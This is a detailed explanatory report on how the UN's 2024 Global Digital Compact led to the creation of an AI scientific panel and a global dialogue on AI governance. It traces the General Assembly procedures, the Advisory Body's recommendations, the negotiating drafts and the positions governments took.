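# How the Global Digital Compact of 2024 created the mandate for a UN AI panel and dialogue

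## The General Assembly, the Summit of the Future and the Compact

On 22 September 2024, the United Nations (UN) General Assembly adopted the *Global Digital Compact* (the Compact), an agreement among governments about digital technology in general. In paragraph 56, governments committed to create two UN bodies on artificial intelligence (AI): an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), in 56(a), and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), in 56(b). The Panel's scientists assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. At the Dialogue, governments discuss AI governance with stakeholders, the UN's term for participants other than governments: companies, civil society, academia and the technical community.

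The Panel has 40 members and published a preliminary report in July 2026, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Paragraph 56 of the Compact does not specify the number of members, any dates or a host city. In paragraph 57, governments left these details to a further negotiation, which ended in August 2025 with resolution 79/325.

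### What an Assembly resolution can do

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Its annual sessions open in September and are numbered, so resolution 79/1 is the first resolution of the 79th session. Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the Assembly discuss nearly anything within the Charter's scope and "make recommendations" to member states about it.

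A General Assembly recommendation is much weaker than a treaty. A treaty binds a state because that state has agreed to it, normally by ratifying it, and states don't ratify Assembly resolutions. *The GA Handbook* (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, 2017), a guide from the Swiss mission to the UN, lists only one kind of binding Assembly decision, which sets what each state must pay towards the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets. Each government can choose whether to carry out the rest. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, written for student simulations, describes only Security Council decisions as binding. That overlooks the budget, but the difference doesn't affect a text on AI. The Compact therefore doesn't oblige any state to pass an AI law or any company to act.

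The General Assembly has authority within the UN. Article 22 of the Charter allows it to establish the subsidiary organs it thinks necessary, Article 17 gives it control of the budget, and Article 98 requires the Secretary-General to perform the functions it entrusts to him. The Assembly can therefore create a scientific panel, set the number of members and tell the Secretary-General to find them, even though it cannot make any government regulate AI.

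The verbs in a UN resolution usually show who is being instructed to act. In Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the Panel and the Dialogue, the General Assembly "establishes" both bodies and "decides" that the Dialogue will meet every year. It "requests" the Secretary-General to recommend 40 names, which in UN language is an instruction, but only "encourages" states and private donors to contribute money. Ruder and colleagues describe this as the ordinary pattern, in which the Assembly makes requests of the Secretary-General and subsidiary bodies but invites or, at most, urges member states to act.

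The Compact, by contrast, is a declaration in the first person plural, with sentences that begin "We recognize", "We commit" or "We call on". Paragraph 56 is only a commitment to establish the Panel. The Panel did not exist until eleven months later, when the Assembly used the word "establishes".

Money limits the Assembly's power to create bodies. Before the Assembly may adopt a draft that would cost more than the budget provides for, the UN Secretariat must prepare a statement of the cost and the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, must consider it. Ruder and colleagues explain that drafters sometimes try to avoid this process by writing "within available resources" into the text, though the Secretariat can still issue a cost statement. The Assembly used a similar phrase in 2025, when it asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources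 and mandates".

### How governments negotiate a text

Roughly 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, which means only that no state asked for a vote. A government that dislikes several paragraphs may still let the text pass and then explain its reservations in a speech. States prefer consensus partly because nothing compels them to act on a resolution, and a state that lost a vote on one would have little reason to do so.

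The preference for consensus also gives small delegations leverage. One formal objection is enough to block consensus, and the United Nations' *Action Phase*, another part of the guide for student simulations, describes how delegates use that power to extract concessions. But if one state holds out too long, the others can call a vote, win it, and drop the concessions they had made, which annoys every other delegation that had won something. Consensus texts are likely to contain such concessions, often as vague words that replaced precise ones in an earlier draft.

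Most resolutions start with a member state that writes a draft and looks for co-sponsors. For large texts that should not belong to any one country, the President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators to run the negotiation and write the drafts. Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia were the co-facilitators for the Compact. Their first negotiating text, called the zero draft, ran to 13 pages and went to member states on 1 April 2024. Revisions of a zero draft are numbered (Rev. 1, Rev. 2 and so on), and delegations work through a draft in meetings called readings. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, a calendar of the later negotiation on resolution 79/325, shows how long these steps can take. Consultations began in January 2025, the co-facilitators issued papers outlining possible elements at the end of February and a zero draft on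 19 March, and delegations had reached a fifth reading by 12 May.

Ruder and colleagues made up a resolution on the benefits of chocolate to show how wording changes during negotiations. The draft expresses support for promoting "Swiss chocolate". The European Union and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, both propose deleting "Swiss", and the facilitator records this in square brackets beside the word. Other delegations reserve their position on a later paragraph until they have heard from their health ministries. The adopted version omits "Swiss". When delegations cannot agree on new wording, they often fall back on "agreed language", meaning phrases from earlier resolutions. A phrase carries more weight if the earlier resolution passed by consensus than if it went to a vote.

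The silence procedure comes near the end of negotiations. The co-facilitators circulate what they hope is the final text and set a deadline that gives delegates time to get approval from their capitals. If no state objects by then, the text counts as agreed. An objection "breaks silence" and generally sends the negotiators back to work. During the pandemic, the Assembly also used silence to make formal decisions because it could not hold votes. Under the United Nations (2020) rules for that period, the President could return a draft to the co-facilitators with the objections, and a revised draft could then go through a second round of silence. In ordinary times, silence settles the wording, and the Assembly then formally adopts the text in plenary, the full meeting of all members.

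Two more expressions recur in the Compact's AI clauses. "Terms of reference and modalities" are the rules that set a UN body's purpose, membership, working methods, and meeting times and places, such as a three-year term for Panel members or a two-day limit on each Dialogue. A meeting "in the margins of" another takes place alongside an existing one, not as a separate conference.

### From the 2019 panel to the Summit of the Future

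The Compact grew out of earlier UN work on digital issues and was not at first about AI. UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a set of slides produced by the co-facilitators' process in April 2024, traces it to the World Summit on the Information Society, a two-part UN conference on the internet and development held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The more direct line starts in 2019 with the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of experts advising Secretary-General António Guterres. (It is unrelated to the scientific Panel of paragraph 56.) Guterres followed it in 2020 with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, in which he proposed, among much else, an advisory body on AI. In October 2023 he convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), made up of 39 experts serving in a personal capacity.

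Also in 2020, member states marked the UN's 75th anniversary with a declaration that included a commitment to stronger digital cooperation. Guterres took this up in "Our Common Agenda", his 2021 report on the future of the UN. He called for a Global Digital Compact, which governments would agree at a Summit of the Future in September 2024 (International Institute for Sustainable Development [IISD], 2024).

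Consultations began in February 2023, and by the following spring they had included 15 meetings with more than 5,000 participants and over 400 written contributions. An adviser in the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy told Davies (2024), in *What is the UN's Global Digital Compact*, that technology companies were active in the consultations. Governments negotiated the text only in the last months, from April to September 2024.

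The Summit opened in New York on 22 September 2024. That day the General Assembly adopted *The Pact for the Future* (resolution 79/1) without a vote. The Pact covers the whole of the UN's work and has two annexes, the Compact (Annex I) and a Declaration on Future Generations (Annex II).

Governments set five objectives in the Compact. The first is to close digital divides, the gaps in access to technology between and within countries, and so speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. The second concerns a fair share in the digital economy, the third an open and safe online space that respects human rights, and the fourth data governance. The fifth is to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". In the zero draft, the fifth objective was broader, covering "emerging technologies"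 with AI as the only named example.

The AI objective takes up paragraphs 50 to 63. The first six paragraphs set out principles and general aims. Paragraph 56 promises two new bodies, the Panel and the Dialogue, and paragraph 57 requires a further negotiation. The remaining six deal with technical standards, languages, training, computing power and finance. Most of the commitments under the other objectives have a 2030 deadline, but the promise of the Panel and the Dialogue has no date. The Compact covers only the "non-military domain", so weapons fall outside it. It ends with arrangements for follow-up. The main one is a High-level review, at which the Assembly will assess the Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

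### Why AI governance came to the UN in 2024

By 2024 governments had produced a good many declarations on AI, nearly all of them in groups that most countries do not belong to. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) put numbers on this. The Advisory Body took seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
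- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a ministers' statement of the G7 group of rich democracies (2023)
- the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024)

It then counted the states party to each. Seven countries were party to all seven, and 118 were party to none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None were in the group of Western European and other states.

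The first of those totals partly reflects the choice of sample. The seven countries are the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and since the list includes a G7 statement, no other country could have scored seven out of seven. Without that statement, nine countries would be party to all the remaining texts. The 118 would not change, though, and the case for a UN role rests on that number. However, the Advisory Body left out regional initiatives and did not count a country as involved merely because the European Union or the African Union was. It also excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the Assembly's own resolutions, to which the 118 did have access. The count therefore shows that these countries had no seat when the best-known international texts were drawn up, not that they had no AI policy.

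Besides fairness, the Advisory Body gave a practical reason for including all countries. It argued that AI systems and their effects cross borders, so rules that cover only some countries leave room for a race to the bottom on safety and rights, and separate groups of countries may end up with incompatible rules. However, a forum that includes everyone may agree on less, and the first Dialogue provides some evidence of this. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compared what delegations said there. The EU, Australia and Uruguay spoke of grounding AI in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights.

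The Assembly had taken up AI twice in the months before the Summit. On 21 March 2024 it adopted resolution 78/265, its first on the subject, which the United States had drafted. The resolution combines development aims, such as closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, with a call for AI systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy". It encourages governments to develop regulation, according to IISD's *UNGA steers use of safe, secure, trustworthy AI for sustainable development* (2024), and it has a clause on giving up AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. Nover (2024), writing for GZERO Media, fairly called that clause a pledge, though it does not legally bind any state. An Associated Press story published by PBS, *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is…* (2024), took the absence of a vote to mean that all 193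 members supported the text. That may overstate the support, because 123 states co-sponsored the resolution and the others only refrained from asking for a vote.

China led the second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. It deals with capacity-building, the UN's term for the training, equipment and money that allow a country to use and develop a technology for itself. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) reported that it focuses mainly on developing countries. More than 140 states sponsored it, and the United States supported it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" and thanked Washington for its positive role, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He then attacked a proposed US rule to restrict American investment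 in Chinese AI and computer chips.

Neither resolution set up a standing body on AI, but they gave the Compact's negotiators language that had already been agreed by consensus. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", from the title of the American resolution, appears in paragraphs 51 and 59 of the Compact. Capacity-building, the subject of the Chinese resolution, takes up most of paragraphs 60 to 63.

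## The advisory body's seven recommendations and their timing

While governments were negotiating the Compact, the Advisory Body was preparing its own proposals for AI governance. Two of its seven recommendations closely resemble the Panel and the Dialogue. The Compact's zero draft of 1 April 2024 already contained a panel and a dialogue, and the Advisory Body published its recommendations on 19 September, three days before the Assembly adopted the Compact. These dates cast doubt on a common account of paragraph 56, which is that governments took the Panel and the Dialogue from the Advisory Body.

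### Membership and terms of reference

Guterres convened the Advisory Body for 12 months from 26 October 2023. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the body's 39 members came from 33 countries, and he selected them from more than 2,000 nominations. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister, and James Manyika, a Google executive. The other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. None of the members represented a government or an employer.

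The terms of reference, which the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence reprinted in its final report, provided for 38 members and a "member Secretary". The members had to produce a broad analysis of the options for international AI governance by 31 December 2023. Their second report, due by 31 August 2024, could include detailed recommendations on "the functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". Donors funded the work, and a small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, supported it. Gill was also one of the 39 people on the body, presumably as the member Secretary.

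Both reports carry a notice that the text represents "a majority consensus" and that no member need agree with every point. This is a looser standard than consensus in the General Assembly, and it also means that no government had agreed to anything in either report.

### The interim report of December 2023

The members wrote their first report in under two months. Manyika said they held about 400 meetings, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*, a transcript from Davos in January 2024. The report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), came out on 21 December and contains five guiding principles. AI governance should include and benefit everyone, serve the public interest, and develop together with data governance. It should also work through a universal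 network of institutions and stakeholders, and rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the SDGs.

The members then listed seven functions that an international system for governing AI should perform:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it implies, including by horizon scanning, which means looking out for risks before they arrive.
2. Make the rules of different countries work together, and ground them in international norms.
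3. Develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management.
4. Help countries to develop and use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Cooperate on talent, computing power, data and open-source models.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
7. Secure compliance with agreed norms, which might have to be legally binding.

The list runs from functions the members called soft to those they called hard. They broke these into 15 smaller tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up. They estimated 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment and regular meetings of stakeholders, and 36 months for enforcement, verification and an emergency response capacity (with "off-switches").

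They did not propose an institution to do any of this. Marietje Schaake, a member from Stanford University, said in Davos that some colleagues had wanted "to put a marker down now", because otherwise nobody would care about the report. She thought it inappropriate to announce, after about six weeks of work, that they knew how to govern AI globally. Manyika added that most members did not think they could simply copy an existing model, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Guterres agreed that the report contained no "concrete specific proposal" and thought this was right because the members were opening a discussion.

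In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), David Kaye, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, pointed out that the body's members had listed seven functions without indicating which would be advisable at that time. He also objected that they had never mentioned the UN's human rights office, and had complained about the concentration of power in a few companies without considering competition law. The members took up both of these objections in their final report, though it mentions competition law mainly as a possible subject for workshops.

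### The seven recommendations of September 2024

The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals for Global* (2024), the press release for the final report, confirms the publication date of 19 September. The members had by then held more than 50 consultation events and read over 250 written submissions. They recommended that the UN create:

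1. an international scientific panel on AI
2. a policy dialogue on AI governance
3. an AI standards exchange, to bring together the organisations that write technical standards
4. a capacity development network, to link training centres around the world
5. a global fund for AI, to help countries that cannot afford computing power, data and training
6. a global AI data framework, with common principles for the data used to train AI systems
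7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six

The advisory body did not recommend an agency, although its terms of reference had invited the members to plan one. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They also doubted the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear material is hard to obtain and largely under state control, whereas AI is spread across many companies and countries, and its military uses are neither expensive to develop nor difficult to hide.

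The members took seriously the argument that governments may respond too late if they wait for a clear threat before creating an agency, because AI moves quickly and its workings are opaque. As a compromise, they suggested that the scientific panel keep the question under review, and they named developments that might justify an agency, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain.

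The Advisory Body had thus dropped most of the interim report's last two functions, emergency response and compliance, before governments had to vote on anything. What remained was mainly a suggestion that states voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents at the policy dialogue. Both the Advisory Body and the Compact's negotiators settled for softer institutions.

### What the zero draft could have taken from the Advisory Body

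The United Nations zero draft of 1 April 2024 contained four institutions that resemble recommendations in the final report: a scientific panel, an annual dialogue, a fund and a coordinating office. The Advisory Body is very unlikely to have settled its recommendations by then. In its press release for the interim report, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the UN had invited comments until the end of 31 March, the day before the zero draft came out. Of the members' expert sessions on particular subjects, only the one on education, on 29 March, took place before 1 April. The members surveyed experts on AI risks in May and met in Singapore on 29 May. By the UN's account, they then produced the final report in under three months.

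At least one outside organisation thought the drafters had moved too early. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, accepted in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) that the UN could do useful work on AI governance, but asked governments "not to pre-empt the outcomes" of the Advisory Body's work. It also wanted the UN to assess the effect on human rights before setting up any new body.

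If the drafters borrowed from the Advisory Body, they must have used its interim report or private conversations. The panel is the strongest evidence that they used the interim report. That report, published in December, described an independent, expert-led process, similar to the IPCC, that would inform policymakers "say every six months". The zero draft proposes a panel that issues reports every six months and draws on horizon scanning. The final report proposes an annual report with quarterly digests, so the zero draft's schedule matches the interim report's instead.

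Other wording in the zero draft also matches the interim report. Under paragraph 46, international AI governance should promote scientific consensus, support interoperability, harmonise norms, safety standards and risk management, build capacity and share benefits. These tasks correspond closely to the first five functions in the interim report, in much the same order, but the list omits emergencies and compliance. Paragraph 2 warns of the "misuse and missed use" of digital technology. The interim report used "missed uses" to mean benefits that people forgo through too much caution, and Manyika had singled out the phrase in Davos.

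The interim report offered less on the zero draft's other three institutions, the dialogue, the fund and the office. It included regular meetings of stakeholders to compare AI policies and suggested a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems. Both ideas reappear in the zero draft's dialogue. The Advisory Body did not propose a fund and only asked readers what kind of financing would be needed, whereas the zero draft included a fund with a target of 100 million dollars at its launch in 2025. The members also called for a "new organizational structure" to coordinate and supervise AI governance. The zero draft's office would coordinate the UN's work on all digital technology and have no supervisory role, so it looks more like an extension of the technology envoy's office than an idea from the Advisory Body.

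The Secretary-General's staff were well placed to turn these functions into institutions between January and April. Gill belonged to the Advisory Body, his office housed its secretariat, and Kaye credited him with pushing the interim report forward. His office also worked on the Compact, and the adviser who described the Compact consultations to Davies was a member of it. In Davos, Guterres had picked out three of the seven functions, namely permanent horizon scanning, capacity-building for developing countries, and interoperability. Less than three months later, the zero draft included a panel that would use horizon scanning, a fund for skills and computing power, and a dialogue on interoperability.

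Still, this evidence is circumstantial. The zero draft does not mention the Advisory Body or give a source for the four institutions, and the two co-facilitators, not Gill, were formally responsible for it. The Advisory Body also updated member states on its work on 25 March, a week before the draft went out, so delegations could have passed on ideas themselves. Some of the ideas were already common. Guterres said in Davos that people in the media and at other meetings were calling for an AI equivalent of the IPCC or of the UN's aviation agency. A drafter could have thought of a scientific panel without reading the interim report, though the six-month interval would then be quite a coincidence.

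The Compact negotiations may also have influenced the Advisory Body. When its members wrote their final report in the summer of 2024, the Compact's zero draft had been public for months. They said they had kept in mind "what could realistically be achieved within a year". A panel and a dialogue that governments were already negotiating would easily have met that test.

Negotiators seem to have kept using the interim report after April. In paragraph 55(a) of the Compact, governments commit to assessing "the future directions and implications" of AI systems. That phrase comes from the title of the interim report's first function and is not in the zero draft.

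### The recommendations and the Compact compared

Guterres made the two sets of proposals easy to confuse. In the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone in Efforts to Ensure*, his message for the launch of the final report, he fully supported all seven recommendations and urged governments to be bold at that week's Summit. His list of the recommendations included "a Global Dialogue on AI Governance", the Compact's name for what the advisory body's members had called a "policy dialogue".

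The table sets each recommendation beside the matching paragraphs of the zero draft and the Compact. "Kept" means governments promised the same kind of body. "Weakened" means they accepted the aim but did not promise the body, and "replaced" means they chose an arrangement that covers more than AI. These labels compare the texts and do not imply that negotiators started from the Advisory Body's version.

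| Recommendation (19 September 2024) | Zero draft (1 April 2024) | Compact (22 September 2024) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | 49(a): panel | 56(a): panel | Kept |
| 2. Policy dialogue | 49(b): annual dialogue | 56(b): dialogue | Kept |
| 3. Standards exchange | 49(c): appeal to standards organisations | 58: appeal to standards organisations | Weakened |
| 4. Capacity development network | 49(d): partnerships | 60 to 62: partnerships and existing mechanisms | Weakened |
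| 5. Global fund | 50(b) and 51: fund of 100 million dollars | 63: request for voluntary financing options | Weakened |
| 6. AI data framework | 38: talks on data definitions and standards | 48: working group on data governance | Replaced |
| 7. AI office | 61: office for digital technology | 72: request for a proposal for a digital technology office | Replaced |

Governments kept all seven subjects in the Compact, at least in part, but promised only two of the recommended bodies. The zero draft had already covered all seven in April, more than five months before the Advisory Body's final report. On standards, capacity-building, data and the office, the Compact is closer to the zero draft than to the Advisory Body's recommendations. Governments retreated from the zero draft on the fund, and the Advisory Body's support for one did not reverse that.

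Paragraph 63, on financing, is the only paragraph of the Compact's AI objective that names the Advisory Body. In it, governments decline to create the global fund that the Advisory Body recommended, and instead ask the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options that take its recommendations on the fund into account. The Advisory Body's final report came out only three days before the Assembly adopted this text, so the negotiators almost certainly knew about the fund recommendation before the report was published. Paragraph 56, in which governments promise the panel and the dialogue, does not credit the Advisory Body.

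## How the text was negotiated, April to September 2024

The zero draft does not mention the Advisory Body, but its drafters almost certainly borrowed from the Body's work. Chola Milambo, one of the two ambassadors responsible for the draft, presented it to governments on 5 April 2024. He said its AI proposals reflected priorities from the Assembly's first AI resolution, the Advisory Body's work so far, and the comments he and his colleague had received, according to Digital Watch's transcript of the meeting, *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). He did not say which proposals came from which source.

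Milambo and Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden led the drafting until the end. Some accounts name Rwanda as Sweden's partner because the two countries ran the first consultations in 2023, but Zambia had replaced Rwanda by the time drafting began. In his letter of 1 April accompanying the zero draft, the President of the General Assembly named only Sweden and Zambia (United Nations, 2024). He also referred to a letter of 10 October 2023, which probably announced the change.

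### The calendar of drafts

Eneström and Milambo produced a zero draft and at least four revisions in five months. The third and fourth revisions first became public through leaks.

| Text | Date (2024) | What governments did with it | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 1 April | First reading on 2 and 3 May | Official |
| Rev. 1 | 15 May | Second reading on 6 and 7 June | Official |
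| Rev. 2 | 26 June | Consultations until 3 July | Official |
| Rev. 3 | 11 July | Broke silence by 16 July | Leak, later official |
| Rev. 4 | 27 August | Silence procedure until 29 August | Leak |
| Later text | 6 September | Unclear | In circulation by 13 September |
| Final text, annexed to the Pact | 22 September | Adopted it without a vote | Official |

The timetable slipped from the start. The co-facilitators had hoped to finish the first reading in one day, 12 April. The Group of 77 asked for more time to consult capitals, and the reading took place on 2 and 3 May, the dates that had been planned for the second reading. In a letter dated 15 May, the co-facilitators wrote that many delegations considered the zero draft a solid basis for negotiation, and they enclosed Rev. 1 (United Nations, 2024). Delegations went through Rev. 1 section by section in June (IISD, 2024).

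On 3 June, Eneström and Milambo wrote that they wanted to circulate Rev. 2 before a meeting on 20 June and reach consensus before the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's yearly review of the SDGs. They had reserved 3 July in case delegations needed another session. Rev. 2 came out on 26 June, according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024), so governments had it for a week before the 3 July session.

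The AI clauses were still changing. In Rev. 1, the co-facilitators extended the scientific panel's scope to other emerging technologies and turned the global dialogue into a "contact group", according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024). They reversed both changes six weeks later in Rev. 2.

### What governments wanted on AI

Twenty-two speakers, some representing blocs, responded to the zero draft on 5 April. Digital Watch's machine-generated transcript contains errors, such as "Sierra draft" for "zero draft", so it is a fair guide to what delegations wanted but not to their exact words. No speaker opposed a scientific assessment of AI, but speakers disagreed about how far the UN should lead on AI governance and whether it needed new bodies to do so.

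Uganda spoke for the Group of 77 and China. The group considered the draft's AI proposals a good basis. It wanted all countries to take part on equal terms, the UN to have the leading role, and more capacity-building and technology transfer to developing countries. It objected that the drafters had hedged the technology transfer passages too heavily, for example by making transfers voluntary. China endorsed this statement and added that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance. It wanted developing countries to have full access to AI and a stronger voice in governing it.

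The United States praised the draft as a whole but was unenthusiastic about new institutions. It argued that any proposal for the UN to govern AI should rest on rigorous analysis, fit the mandates of UN bodies and avoid repeating existing work. It preferred to explore how to support existing UN bodies. It also wanted the Compact to build on the resolution it had just steered through the Assembly, by emphasising how AI could serve the SDGs.

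The EU's ambassador responded cautiously to the zero draft. The EU found the AI objective very detailed and ambitious, and asked what UN action would add and whether it was feasible. It wanted governance to be "risk-based", meaning stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. It also suggested that forums outside the UN, such as the Global Partnership on AI, might be better equipped for some of the work. It committed only to further discussion of the scientific panel.

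Other rich countries were more direct. The United Kingdom said that governments needed more detail and a proper discussion before they created permanent UN structures such as the panel and the annual dialogue. Canada was deeply concerned about the number and size of the new institutions and funds across the draft. It proposed that the technology envoy's office first map existing initiatives, including those on AI. Switzerland asked for an analysis of gaps in AI governance, and Japan wanted to see which commitments existing institutions could carry out before anyone considered creating new ones.

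Developing countries shared some of these worries. The Group of 77 accepted that new bodies should fill a gap or strengthen what existed, and both it and Japan pointed to the UN's shortage of cash. The two sides disagreed about what counted as a gap. Most countries do not belong to the Global Partnership on AI, the EU's example. A forum can do competent work on AI and still leave those countries without a seat, so objecting to duplication does not answer their complaint. The objection has some force against the panel, because a scientific assessment can be useful to countries that had no part in writing it.

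Several delegations wanted to wait for the Advisory Body. Canada and Australia did not want to pre-empt its final report, which they expected that summer. Singapore, on behalf of 55 small states, asked the co-facilitators to keep the AI language open until the recommendations were ready. The recommendations came far too late for governments to negotiate over them.

Costa Rica welcomed the panel, the dialogue and the fund, but asked a question nobody else raised: who would take the decisions that the panel and the dialogue were supposed to inform? It saw a vacuum there and favoured a specific body for emerging technologies.

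Russia did not speak on 5 April. Its objections in September were about sovereignty and how the negotiations were conducted, and do not show what it wanted on AI.

Evidence about positions after April is weaker. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024), a commentary written after the events of mid-July, described a clash between the United States and China over the development of AI. By Surasky's account, the EU was readier than either to impose restrictions, developing countries wanted AI treated as a global good, and even the Group of 77 was divided. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, however, recalled "an impressive, united front" of China and the Group of 77 in favour of more state control over digital governance. His comment appears in *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024), a collection of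 expert comments. Neither man was present at the negotiations. China's endorsement of the group's statement in April fits Komaitis's version, but a bloc of well over a hundred countries could easily have kept its disagreements private.

### The broken silence

The co-facilitators tried to close the negotiation with Rev. 3. United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) is dated 11 July and headed "Draft Under Silence Procedure". Governments received it on Friday 12 July and had until the following Tuesday to object, according to Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024), an assessment by a non-profit that promotes an open internet. Surasky thought it was a diplomatic mistake to start the procedure then. He also noted that the AI section had changed more than any other since Rev. 2, so governments had four days, including a weekend, to clear new language on AI with their capitals.

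They did not stay silent. More than ten states objected, according to Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), an analysis by a German liberal foundation. Surasky gave a partial list of those who had objected by 16 July: the EU, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. He also listed the parts of Rev. 3 that governments were renegotiating:

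- internet governance (paragraphs 26 to 28)
- AI governance (paragraphs 49 to 56)
- follow-up to the Compact (paragraphs 63 to 72)

The AI paragraphs on this list included 55 and 56 (now 56 and 57), which covered the Panel, the Dialogue and the instruction to hold a second negotiation.

Other sources confirm that states broke silence, but both of these lists rest on Surasky alone, who worked from a leaked draft and did not say how he knew who had objected. He is not always accurate. For example, he swaps the American and Chinese resolutions on AI. Still, his list of objectors is plausible. Four of the parties on it (the EU, the United States, Canada and Australia) had expressed doubts about new institutions in April. The Group of 77 had wanted more from the Compact than the others, so Rev. 3 seems to have disappointed both sides. But Surasky did not say which states objected to which paragraphs,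 so the Group of 77 may have objected to something other than the AI clauses, perhaps the weakened passages on finance.

Rev. 4 went to states on 27 August, nearly six weeks after the previous draft. Alexander (2024) made it public the next day on a mailing list run by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, and noted that the AI panel and dialogue were still in the text. Another member of the list gave the deadline for objections as 3 p.m. on 29 August. Israel Rosas of the Internet Society thought the draft good enough, given the differences between governments, and described the compromise as "kicking the can down the road". He was writing about the whole text, but the description also fits the AI clauses, since governments put off the design of both bodies until 2025.

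It is unclear whether this second silence held. On 4 September a subscriber to the same list asked for news of a Rev. 5, and nine days later another quoted from a version dated 6 September. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024), a daily report on the Summit, mentioned "a series of broken silence procedures" before the Summit. That phrase may refer partly to the Pact and the Declaration on Future Generations, which other co-facilitators were negotiating at the same time. But the Friedrich Naumann Foundation wrote that the Assembly had adopted the fourth revision. Most likely, the co-facilitators made further changes after 29 August without giving the new version a number. The passage quoted from the September version, on the "non-military domain", is the same as in the August discussion.

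### Stakeholders after May

Governments had the final say over the Compact from the beginning, but stakeholders commented on it at every stage until the spring of 2024. In April, Switzerland asked that stakeholders be able to propose changes to the text, and Canada wanted them involved in the negotiating sessions, but their access shrank instead. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), by the DNS Research Federation, which studies internet policy, dates the last consultation before the summer to May and the move behind closed doors to July. Eneström and Milambo had planned to present Rev. 2 to stakeholders online on 21 June, but they did not release it until 26 June.

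The UN made matters worse by not publishing Rev. 3 at first, though it had published every earlier draft. On 19 July, 37 signatories, nearly all civil society organisations, complained about this in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). They pointed out that Rev. 3 invited all stakeholders to endorse the Compact, and asked how they could endorse a text "negotiated only among States". The UN later added Rev. 3 to its web page of drafts.

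The signatories objected that the AI clauses in paragraphs 55 and 56 gave them no meaningful part in designing the Panel and the Dialogue. They wanted governments to consult stakeholders about gaps in the current system before proposing any new body. Rev. 3, as Surasky reproduced it, did provide for "consultations with other relevant stakeholders" on the rules for the two bodies, so the dispute was about how much influence those consultations would have. After their experience that summer, the signatories had reason to expect little influence.

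The signatories also feared that new functions at UN headquarters in New York would exclude them and smaller states. Headquarters restricts access, whereas for twenty years most UN work on digital policy had taken place in forums that civil society could attend fairly easily. Switzerland had made a similar point in April about governments and groups with few resources.

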